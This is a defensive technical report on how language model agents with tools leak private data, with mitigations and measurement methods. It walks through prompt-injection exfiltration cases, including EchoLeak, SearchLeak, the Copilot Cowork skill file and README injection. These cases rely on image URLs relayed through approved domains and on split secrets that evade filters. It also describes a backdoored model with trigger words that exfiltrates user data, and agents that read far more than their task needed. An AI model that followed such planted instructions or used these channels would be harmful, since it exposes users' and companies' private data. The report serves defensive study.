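# Preventing sensitive data leakage from language model agents with tool access

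## What an agent can leak and where it keeps it

A large language model is a program that generates text one word or part of a word at a time. It computes each piece from billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a very large body of writing. On its own, the model can only produce text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools it can call to read data or to act, such as by searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. Companies use agents for work that needs access to private records, and an agent with a tool for replying to a customer can also use it to send that customer someone else's records. Security engineers use the term "exfiltration" for moving data to someone who is not entitled to it.

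A company might build an assistant for its support department by fine-tuning a general model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of text, here several years of the company's old support tickets. The assistant reads a shared mailbox and a customer database, fetches web pages, edits documents that staff share with customers and suppliers, and sends email. It could find one customer's address in the mailbox or database and reveal it to another customer, or it could reproduce a paragraph it memorized during fine-tuning from a ticket that a customer wrote in 2021.

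### The agent loop

The model in this assistant never touches the mailbox or the database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a contract between application and model. The application lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model outputs a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call, and ordinary software outside the model carries it out. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer a customer who complains of a double charge:

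1. The employee types the request.
2. The software around the model, often called the runtime, assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the company's standing instructions, the request, descriptions of the tools and any saved history.
3. The model outputs a tool call, for instance a request to open the customer's latest email.
4. The runtime executes the call and fetches the email.
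5. The runtime adds the email to the context and sends everything back to the model, which may output another call, this time to the customer database. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a call.

An agent's context accumulates data over the course of a task. In the loop that Anthropic documents, each new request includes the original messages, the model's reply and the tool results, so a database row that the runtime fetched in the third round can still be in the context when the model writes an email in the ninth. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how personal agents leak private data, identifies this accumulation as a source of risk because it puts information from different owners, with different levels of trust, into one context.

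Between steps 3 and 4, a defender's software can inspect a tool call and refuse it before anything happens. Whether the company can do this depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers, and these have usually finished by the time the company's application sees the response. A company that wants its own software to check every web request before it is sent would have to run the fetching tool itself.

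Most agents get their tools from several suppliers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the protocol (MCP) as an open standard to replace the custom code that each new data source used to require. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, such as a front end to the customer database. The host is the application that contains the agent, and it opens a separate client for each server. By July 2026, developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and Claude's directory listed over 950 servers.

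An MCP tool call is a short message with a method, a tool name and arguments. Since the release announced by Model Context Protocol (2026), the method and tool name also travel in the message's headers, so a network gateway can allow or refuse a call without opening the body. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can detect that the assistant is sending an email but not what the email contains.

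The Model Context Protocol's architecture documentation states that the full conversation should stay with the host and that no server should be able to see into another. This isolates the servers from each other, but the model writes the arguments of each call from the whole context, so an address from the database server can still reach the mail server in a well-formed request.

### Weights and context

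The company assistant can therefore hold sensitive data in both its weights and its context. Its weights may contain pieces of the old tickets from fine-tuning, which stay there until the company retrains or replaces the model. Its context contains whatever the runtime has put there for the current task. A user can get text out of the weights without any tool being involved, either by happening on the right prompt or by using an extraction attack, which is a set of queries designed to make a model output its training text.

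Mireshghallah and Li (2025) draw the same distinction in *Position*, which argues that privacy research has focused too narrowly on memorised training text. They describe a model as a data store when it regurgitates training data, and as an autonomous agent when it leaks conversations or retrieved documents through its inputs and outputs. They classified 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92 percent dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8 percent covered leakage from an agent's context and two other topics. The survey *Navigating the Risks* (2024) had already treated the two kinds of leakage separately, with different countermeasures for each.

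Many agents also keep a memory, a file or database of notes about earlier sessions. It sits outside the model, and its contents reach the model only when the runtime copies them into the context. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a memory an agent would reveal. They planted canaries, made-up secrets in the form of random codes, in old conversations and then asked the agent for them, sometimes directly and sometimes with a fake debugging command. When the memory stored raw conversation and the runtime retrieved three passages at a time, an agent built on the Gemma 3 12B model revealed about 83 percent of the codes. The codes were random and new, so the model could not have learned them in training.

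Storing only a list of key facts cut extraction by about 60 percent, but it also lowered the agent's recall of things the user wanted it to know by roughly five percentage points. In a smaller test of 50 conversations, the secret could still be recovered from a summary about a fifth of the time after the original record was deleted. Every deletion method that also dealt with the summaries reduced this to zero. However, random codes are easier to drop from a summary than a home address or a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues concede that real deletion requests concern facts that an agent can paraphrase, and their exact-match test would miss those paraphrases.

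A measure that protects one store does not protect the other. The company can strip names from the tickets before fine-tuning, or it can train with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome. Neither affects a row that the assistant fetched from the customer database this morning, because that row was never in the training data. Disconnecting the database does not remove memorised tickets from the model's weights. If a customer requests erasure, deleting the database row keeps it out of future contexts, provided no copy survives in a memory or a log, but does not change the weights. A scanner on outgoing email may catch a secret from either store if it recognises the secret, because it examines the text being sent.

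Data can also pass from the context into the weights. If the company fine-tunes the assistant's next version on saved transcripts, any database rows in them become training data. The commercial terms of the model's supplier also matter, because the supplier may train on conversations too. Mireshghallah and Li found in September 2025 that the major consumer chat services trained on conversations by default unless users opted out, while business customers generally had contractual protection.

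### Four causes of leakage

An agent can leak data by mistake, without an attacker. For example, an assistant with two customers' invoices in its context may quote the wrong one. Shim and colleagues cite several benchmarks in which agents overshared during routine tasks. In one of them, PrivacyLens, adding privacy instructions to the prompt reduced inappropriate disclosure but did not eliminate it.

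A manipulative correspondent is someone the agent is supposed to deal with who persuades it to disclose information it should withhold. In a scenario that Shim and colleagues use, Jane Thompson's agent holds Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife Emily wants it. An earlier defence instructed the agent to verify identity and obtain consent whenever someone requested information. It worked well against false urgency and impersonation, with leak rates of 1.9 to 3.0 percent. Emily instead creates a shared page and invites Jane to fill in a section of professional notes. The agent treats this as collaboration, never starts the consent check, and writes about Mark's health on the page. This attack and two others that also avoided looking like requests leaked between 43.8 and 75.6 percent of the sensitive items without using hidden instructions.

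In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read for some other purpose, and the model follows them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes these instructions to a third party, neither the user nor the AI. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview. An attacker targeting the company assistant might hide instructions in a web page or a complaint in the mailbox.

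The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022, modelling it on SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison misleads people about the cure. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model more likely to ignore planted instructions, but David C doubts that it can ever guarantee this, and calls such models "inherently confusable".

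The attacks have become more like confidence tricks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It begins as a dull note about restructuring, then tells the reader's assistant that it has full authorisation and asks it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Models have improved a good deal since. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had a sixth as many injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. But a company still has to plan for the attempts that succeed, above all when one agent combines the capabilities listed in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content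 and a way to communicate with the outside.

The last cause is a compromised tool or model. Postmark, an email delivery company, warned its customers about an MCP package that used its name without permission. The impostor gained trust by publishing fifteen versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. An agent using that package could have chosen the right recipient and written a harmless message, and any check on its tool call would have passed, because the theft took place inside the tool after the call. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) described servers, posing as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges, that launched data-stealing software on Windows machines before the agent had used them. The model itself can also be compromised. Zhang and Pei (2026) showed in *Your LLM Agent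 Can Leak Your Data* that someone who distributes a fine-tuned model can build in a hidden behaviour that sends users' stored information out through its tools.

A test usually covers only some of these causes. Shim and colleagues, for instance, assume that the tools are trustworthy and exclude prompt injection, so their leak rates cover manipulative correspondents but not a package like the false Postmark one.

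### Controls, and how to score a detector

Controls against leakage fall into three groups. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data in storage or on its way out and blocks or flags anything that matches a rule, such as the format of a card number. Training-time measures change the training data or procedure to limit what the model's weights retain. Agent-level controls restrict which tools the agent can call, where it can send data and who may receive which data.

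Anything that flags sensitive text makes two kinds of mistake, and one overall score can hide both. Suppose the company assistant sends 1,000 emails in a month, and 40 of them contain customer data that should not leave the company. A scanner flags 50 emails, of which 30 contain such data and 20 are harmless. It misses the other 10 emails that contain customer data.

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner lets it pass |
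|---|---|---|
| Email contains sensitive data | 30 | 10 (false negatives) |
| Email is harmless | 20 (false positives) | 940 |

Recall is the share of sensitive emails that the scanner finds, here 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are sensitive, here 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. The scanner classified 970 of the 1,000 emails correctly, which a vendor could advertise as 97 percent accuracy, but a scanner that never flagged anything would be 96 percent accurate.

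The ten false negatives are leaks. The twenty false positives take up staff time, and if there are too many, people start approving alarms without reading them. Stricter rules usually reduce false negatives but increase false positives.

Recall is also a less useful measure when an attacker is trying to evade the detector. Willison objects to products that promise to catch 95 percent of prompt injections, arguing that 95 percent is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of getting through, twenty attempts would give a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that.

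## Listing the ways data can leave through tools

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an outsider could steal data from an agent. An agent is exposed if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally, and a single tool can provide all three abilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request.

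Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, a running collection of such cases, claims that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three parts. Outside communication is generally the easiest to remove. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws Willison listed from 2023 to 2025, in products from ChatGPT to Slack, usually by closing the route the stolen data had taken.

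### Testing the trifecta

Removing private data leaves an attacker nothing to steal, but it is difficult to recognise what is private. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chat application, which extracted the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memories of past conversations.

Removing untrusted content is harder, because attackers can write in places that people trust. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Told Me to Do It* with README files, which explain how to install software. They collected 500 from public GitHub projects in five programming languages and added instructions to send out a private file. They then gave samples of these files to a commercial computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In up to 85 percent of the attacks, private data reached an outside server. The agent was even more likely to follow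 the instructions when they were on a page linked from the README.

Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people to review three README files each for clarity. None of them identified a planted instruction as suspicious. The reviewers did not know they were in a security test, so the result reflects what a routine reading would catch. The agent's model dates from early 2025, so the 85 percent figure may overstate the risk with current models. Human readers have not changed, though, so a company cannot count on its staff to spot hostile text before the agent reads it.

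An agent can also steal data without reading anything hostile if its model has been compromised. In Zhang and Pei's attack, Back-Reveal, the attacker publishes a compromised model as a specialist assistant, for instance for people who care for Alzheimer's patients. When an ordinary question contains certain words, such as the name of a dementia drug, the model reads the user's stored details and sends them out. Zhang and Pei trained three openly available models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested them in a sandbox with invented users. The models attempted the theft in 94.3 to 98.8 percent of cases when the question contained the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, they did so for at most 0.3 percent of 5,000 general questions. Their scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1 percent, so a company that tested only answer quality would probably not notice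 the problem.

Restricting where this agent can send data would stop the theft, but filtering what it reads would not. Kao and colleagues saw the same effect with another agent, OpenDevin, which found the private file and issued the right command to copy it to the attacker's server. The command failed because the agent's container blocked outgoing traffic.

Willison's claim therefore holds for prompt injection, as long as the company removes the part completely. An agent that reads a web page on Monday, saves a note from it and opens the customer database on Tuesday has combined untrusted content with private data, even though neither session did so alone. The claim does not hold for a compromised model if the company removes only untrusted content, and it does not cover an agent that sends the wrong customer's invoice by mistake. Cutting off communication covers the most cases, but the company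 needs a complete list of channels to do it.

### Web addresses that carry data

The part of a web address after the domain name can hold almost any text, and the server receives that text when someone requests the page, even if the page doesn't exist. If the company assistant requests a page on an attacker's site with a customer's phone number in the address, the attacker can read the number in the server's log.

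In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a web page could make an agent leak a secret without the user noticing. They built an agent on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, put a secret in its context and asked it to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. Over 480 runs, they varied where the instruction appeared on the page, how the agent reached the page, and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The agent sent data in 423 runs, or 88 percent. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the summary the user saw looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent sent nothing to the attacker's address.

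Splitting the secret made the leak harder to recognise. The first outgoing request contained recognisable sensitive data in 97 percent of runs with a whole secret and 26 percent of runs with a split one. However, the agent also failed more often at the task with the split secret, which was more complicated.

In a smaller comparison with 30 runs for each defence, a warning in the agent's instructions reduced leaks from 100 to 67 percent. Marking the web text as untrusted had no effect. Blocking every domain outside a fixed list stopped all the leaks, because software outside the model enforced the block. No leaks occurred with two filters that looked for secrets in the address either, but the model attempted far fewer requests while they were active. This is weak evidence for the filters, because a filter that acts after the model produces a request should not change what the model attempts.

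Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the agent had minimal instructions, and the format for tool calls was spelled out. They also tested only one small model. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but concede that some may resist. Their 88 percent is therefore not an estimate for a current commercial agent. However, anyone who checked only the agent's answers would have missed the leaks, and that problem does not depend on the size of the model.

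How much an administrator can see of a request depends on whose computer sends it. If the company runs the fetching tool, its proxy (the server that outgoing web traffic passes through) can record the full address. If the model's supplier runs the tool, the company's logs may not record the request at all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it had access to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email caused the agent to search the inbox and visit an address that contained the results. The request came from the service's servers, so it could be missing from both the user's browser and the company's monitoring. The researchers who found the flaw reported that the attack worked every time they repeated it.

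A tool can close much of this channel by refusing any address the model composes. Claude's web fetching tool worked this way, but it also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's attack exploited this exception with a site of prepared links, where the agent could spell out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

### Images and previews that load by themselves

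Chat windows usually load the images in an answer automatically. If an agent includes an image link in its answer, the user's browser contacts the linked address and sends whatever data the address contains. The agent has made no tool call, so a check on tool calls would miss the leak. Messaging apps create a similar channel when they fetch link previews.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how researchers at Aim Security used an image to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email, files and chats. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and includes an image in its answer. The image's address contains the most sensitive information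 in the context, and the browser requests that address without a click.

Several safeguards failed to stop this:

- Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let the email through, because the email appeared to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on.

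The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it, so the employee had no sign of where the answer came from.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the flaw was discovered and privately reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw was publicly disclosed on June 11. Customers did not need to do anything, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected. It scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

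A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, described another way to get data out of the same product. The attack starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains a search query, which Copilot treats as instructions. When an employee clicks the link, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox and puts the title of an email, which may include a sign-in code, into an image address. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers to harmless plain text, but only once they were complete. The browser displayed each answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it had already requested the image by then.

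The list of approved domains failed again in SearchLeak. This time the relay was Bing's image search, which also fetched outside addresses on request. Bing was on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the Teams route left this one open. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on June 4, eleven days before Varonis published its account. It rates the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical, records no exploitation, and states that Microsoft had already fixed it and that customers did not need to act.

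During either attack, a company's logs would have shown an employee's browser requesting an image from a Microsoft domain, which is routine traffic. The attacker's domain would have appeared only inside the full address of that request, because a Microsoft server made the final connection. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to look for Copilot search links with unusual or encoded queries and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

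### Outgoing messages and shared places

An agent that sends email or chat messages can deliver data directly to an attacker, and the mail log would show the recipient. One safeguard is to have a person approve each message. Microsoft promised this in its documentation for Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across Microsoft 365 with its user's permissions. In May 2026, however, the security company PromptArmor publicised that the agent could send an email or a Teams message to its own user without approval.

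PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explains how an attacker could use this. The testers added five lines to an 81-line skill file, a set of instructions that a user can upload to teach the agent a task. When they asked the agent to review the week's work, it collected recent files' download links, which work for anyone who has them, and put them in the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which sent the links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and more capable model than the one Kao and colleagues tested. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

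A rule that checks for outside recipients would miss a message from an employee to themselves. The agent's activity display showed that the agent had posted in Teams, but not what it had posted. PromptArmor described the problem as a risk in the product's design and reported no fix from Microsoft. It advised companies to reduce excessive file permissions and to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which prevents the agent from obtaining the links. But blocking downloads also means that employees can read those files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel.

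An agent can leak data without sending a message by writing it to a shared document, a support ticket or a public code project, where anyone with access can collect it later. Emily's shared page in the study by Shim and colleagues was one such channel. If several agents work together, data can also leave through the messages they exchange. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) adds that an agent can expose a file by moving it to a folder with wider permissions. A scanner that reads only what the agent writes would not detect the move.

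Administrators can look for these leaks in a document's version history or the file system's audit log, where the change may appear under the name of the employee whose account the agent uses. Anyone with access to the document can read the leaked data, even if they were added to the sharing list long after the agent made the edit.

### Search queries, memory and logs

A search query sends text written by the agent to another organisation. In Back-Reveal, the compromised model encoded the user's details and sent them disguised as a lookup on a documentation site, sometimes alongside a genuine search. Zhang and Pei placed two filtering products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, between the search results and the model. More than 98 percent of the attacker's replies passed when they contained only relevant information. The filters inspected these replies but not the outgoing request, which carried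 the stolen data.

The attacker's server could also word its replies to make the agent draw more details out of the user. Zhang and Pei estimated that this could yield about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns. They calculated the figure from separate success rates, assuming that users keep answering. When they assumed only a 25 percent chance per turn that the conversation would continue in a useful way, the estimate fell below one detail.

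An administrator who records tool calls can check for a memory lookup followed by an outside request containing a long, unreadable string. A leak in plain words is harder to spot because the request looks like normal work. For example, an assistant that searches the web for a customer's name together with the text of a complaint discloses both to the search company.

Memory carries data into later sessions, where another user or tool may receive it, although it does not send data anywhere by itself. It can also carry an attacker's instructions. Copilot Cowork automatically loads skill files from a folder in the user's OneDrive, so anyone who can write to that folder can influence every later session. PromptArmor notes that administrators have little oversight of these files. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks that separate research teams demonstrated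 within ten days in July.

Logs can collect copies of everything the agent reads. Each request to the model contains the accumulated context, which the runtime, the model's supplier or a monitoring service may store. An agent that reads carelessly can therefore leak data even without an attacker. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that a coding assistant could not find a configuration file and read far more of the computer's settings than it needed. The assistant exposed live passwords and repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions.

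The company cannot inspect its suppliers' logs, but it can plant canaries in its prompts. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos planted them in about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and credentials that would reveal any use. According to BagheeraAltered's *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026), third parties visited the addresses and used the credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Dragos reported evidence of compromised providers, unauthorised access to prompts by companies that sell model use through marketplaces, and poor data handling.

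### Attacks in the wild

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Copilot Cowork attack were demonstrations by security researchers. There is less evidence that criminals steal data from agents by prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, for known patterns of injected instructions, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. They found pranks, search engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away from websites. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and these seemed much less sophisticated than those written for search promotion.

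The scan drew on 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but it left out social media. A public web archive also contains no private email, internal documents or personal skill files, where the EchoLeak and Copilot Cowork instructions were hidden. And a search for known patterns could easily miss an email like EchoLeak's, which read like ordinary office correspondence.

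Interest in prompt injection against agents seems to be growing. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target agents. In December, Alibaba Cloud admitted to sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for their operating instructions (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The company said the prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop sending them.

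Actual misuse is easier to document when it involves a compromised tool or supplier, as with the fake Postmark package and the credentials that Dragos planted. There may be few confirmed thefts by injection partly because these attacks leave so few traces. For example, an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a broken image.

### The company assistant's inventory

The administrator of the support assistant can start by listing the assistant's tools, then add each program that displays its output and each place that stores a copy of its context. For every channel, the administrator needs to know which computer sends the data, because that determines which log to read. The table assumes that the model's supplier runs web fetching and search, and the company runs the other tools.

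| Channel | What moves the data | Who could receive it | What the administrator could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetching | The supplier's server requests an address that contains data | The owner of the site | Nothing in the company's network logs; possibly a record in the supplier's response |
| Web search | The supplier's server submits the query | The search company | The query, if the supplier returns it |
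| Images and link previews | An employee's browser or chat program loads them | The owner of the address, perhaps through an approved domain | Browser traffic in the proxy log, with no matching tool call |
| Email | The company's mail server delivers the message | All recipients, and the owner of any image that loads on opening | Sender, recipients and text |
| Shared documents | The document service saves an edit or a change of folder | Every customer or supplier with access, now or later | An entry in the version history or audit log |
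| Memory | The runtime copies old notes into a new context | Users and tools in later sessions | Changes to the notes, if the company keeps old versions |
| Logs and saved transcripts | The runtime and the supplier store each request | Staff, suppliers and anyone who breaks into their systems | Access to the company's own logs only |
| Tool packages | Code inside the tool copies data after the call | The author of the code | Unexpected connections from the server that runs the tool |

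The mailbox and the email tool alone give this assistant the whole trifecta. The assistant needs customer data and strangers' emails to answer customers, so the company has to control the outgoing channels instead. It should start with web fetching, because requests can go to any site and the company has no log of its own to check. If the company ran the fetching tool itself, it could log requests and refuse them.

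## Measuring what an agent discloses when nobody attacks it

Researchers who measure what an agent leaks without an attacker need a rule for which disclosures count as mistakes, because a support assistant that disclosed nothing would be useless. Many take the rule from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a disclosure is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the terms or purpose of the disclosure.

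Suppose a customer tells the company assistant that she is in hospital and asks for a later delivery. The assistant could pass this on to several people:

| Recipient | Purpose | Should the assistant mention the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| The support employee handling her order | Deciding whether to waive a storage fee | Yes |
| The courier | Delivering on a different day | No, only the new date |
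| The supplier of a faulty part | Sending a replacement | No, only the order details |
| A neighbour who asks about the parcel | Curiosity | No |

The fact is the same in every row, so a filter that checks only the text cannot separate the first row from the others and must block the hospital stay in all of them or none. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) found that removing every sensitive value that their detector found preserved only 20.5 percent of legitimate disclosures. A filter that also checked the recipient preserved 94.1 percent and let through about as many improper disclosures (29 percent, compared with 28 percent when every detected value was removed).

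### Stating a norm and following it

A model may be able to explain that the courier should not be told about the hospital and still mention it when writing to the courier. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *PrivacyLens* to measure this gap. The benchmark contains 493 scenarios, according to *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). For each scenario, Shao and colleagues expanded a privacy norm into a short story and then into a record of an agent's tool calls that stops just before the last action. They asked the model being tested whether the disclosure would be acceptable, and separately had it carry out the last action, such as writing an email. Another model then checked whether this action revealed the protected fact.

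GPT-4 leaked in about 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 percent, even with a prompt that told them to protect privacy. These figures are dated, since both models are from before 2025, but later work also found a gap between recognizing sensitive content and withholding it. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite an evaluation from the PrivacyChecker project in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98 percent of the time but leaked it in roughly a third of interactions. The same project turned PrivacyLens into a live test, where the models leaked more than in the static version.

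One likely reason is that asking about privacy directs the model to the norm, while asking for an email directs it to writing a helpful one. The 98 percent also depends on how hard the question is. In ConfAIde, an older benchmark that Ogundoyin and Ikram describe, agreement between models and people about what was appropriate fell from 0.8 to 0.1 over four levels of increasing complexity.

*AgentDAM*, by Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues (2025), applies a simpler rule, data minimisation, under which an agent should use only the private data its task requires. The agent receives both relevant and irrelevant personal details and has to complete a task on a website. Entering an irrelevant detail counts as a leak. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all leaked details this way. El Yagoubi and colleagues count 246 scenarios in AgentDAM and note that it covers only single agents,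 web tasks and final outputs.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (November 2026) reported a test by Cyberhaven, a data security company that sells protection against such leaks. Cyberhaven tested five models on publishing tasks and gave the agents permission to publish outside the company. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. This shows that agents with such permission can easily misuse it, but not how often they would leak information in everyday work such as answering customers.

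### Memories from earlier tasks

An agent with long-term memory has more irrelevant facts to disclose. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models memories of invented users, each with more than 100 personal attributes, and had the models complete tasks for different recipients. An attribute could be essential in one task and inappropriate in another, so a model could not score well by treating certain attributes as always secret.

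The worst model disclosed 69 percent of the attributes somewhere they did not belong. For GPT-5, the share rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40. It reached 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model disclosed different attributes on different runs. A company that tests each kind of task once could therefore see almost no leaks and still have a considerable problem after a month of use.

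### Messages between agents

The company might divide the support work among several agents, with a coordinator that receives the request and workers that search the database or draft the reply. Each message between them is another disclosure. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined such a system in healthcare and found that a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

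AgentLeak, their benchmark, has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario lists the sensitive facts available and the few that the task requires. The software can record seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files that the agents produce. To find leaks, it looks for canaries and matching data fields, and a language model judges whether other passages reveal the same facts. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured three of the channels on a large scale, in 4,979 runs with five models:

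| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer of a team of agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory of a team | 46.7% |
| Messages within a team | 68.8% |
| Any of the three team channels | 68.9% |

Teams leaked less in their final answers than single agents did, but much more in the steps before. Overall, 68.9 percent of team runs leaked data somewhere, and 27.2 percent leaked it in the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that checking only final answers misses 41.7 percent of violations, but this figure is the difference between those two rates, so it is a share of all team runs. Of the team runs that leaked, about 60 percent leaked nothing in the final answer.

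All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the percentages are historical too. AgentLeak also defines a leak strictly. If a database agent gives a drafting agent a diagnosis that the reply does not need, that counts as a leak even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this exposure from actual harm, but they count it because logs may preserve the message and every extra agent holding the diagnosis could pass it on.

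Ogundoyin and Ikram looked more closely at who receives the data. They ran 485 scenarios without an attacker, using different arrangements of two to ten agents. Disclosure to unauthorized agents added in the larger arrangements rose from 0 to 52.2 percent. The starting figure is zero by definition, because the two-agent arrangement had no added agents. The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent, so anyone who tracked only that rate would not have noticed that the data was reaching more recipients. The choice of framework, the software that connects the agents, changed leakage by a factor of about 150. A company therefore cannot assume that a leak rate from a published test applies to its own system.

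### How risk grows along a chain

Suppose one agent reads a password and passes its notes to k later agents, each of which repeats the password with probability p. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, use a simple formula for the chance that the password reappears. Each agent leaves it out with probability 1 − p. If the agents act independently, all of them leave it out with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one repeats it with probability

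1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With ten later agents, it is about 65 percent.

Agents that read each other's notes do not act independently. Tapwal and colleagues argue that this makes the formula conservative, because an agent that repeats the password gives the next one another copy to repeat. That argument is doubtful, because repetitions after the first do not affect the chance that at least one agent repeats the password. If each of three agents repeats it in 10 percent of runs, and they tend to do so in the same runs, that chance is lower than the 27 percent for independent agents. It falls to 10 percent if the agents always repeat the password together, and it cannot exceed 30 percent, the sum of the three rates, however they influence each other.

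Tapwal and colleagues tested a chain of four agents on 2,000 software tasks in May 2026. Without a defence, 71.2 percent of the tasks leaked a secret. The tasks covered 13 categories of attack, with prompts that used urgency, claims of authority or explicit requests for secrets, so this was not an attack-free test. But the leak rate was similar under low pressure (70.4 percent) and high pressure (73.5 percent), which suggests that much of the leakage came from the way the agents shared data. A run with no pressure would have tested this better.

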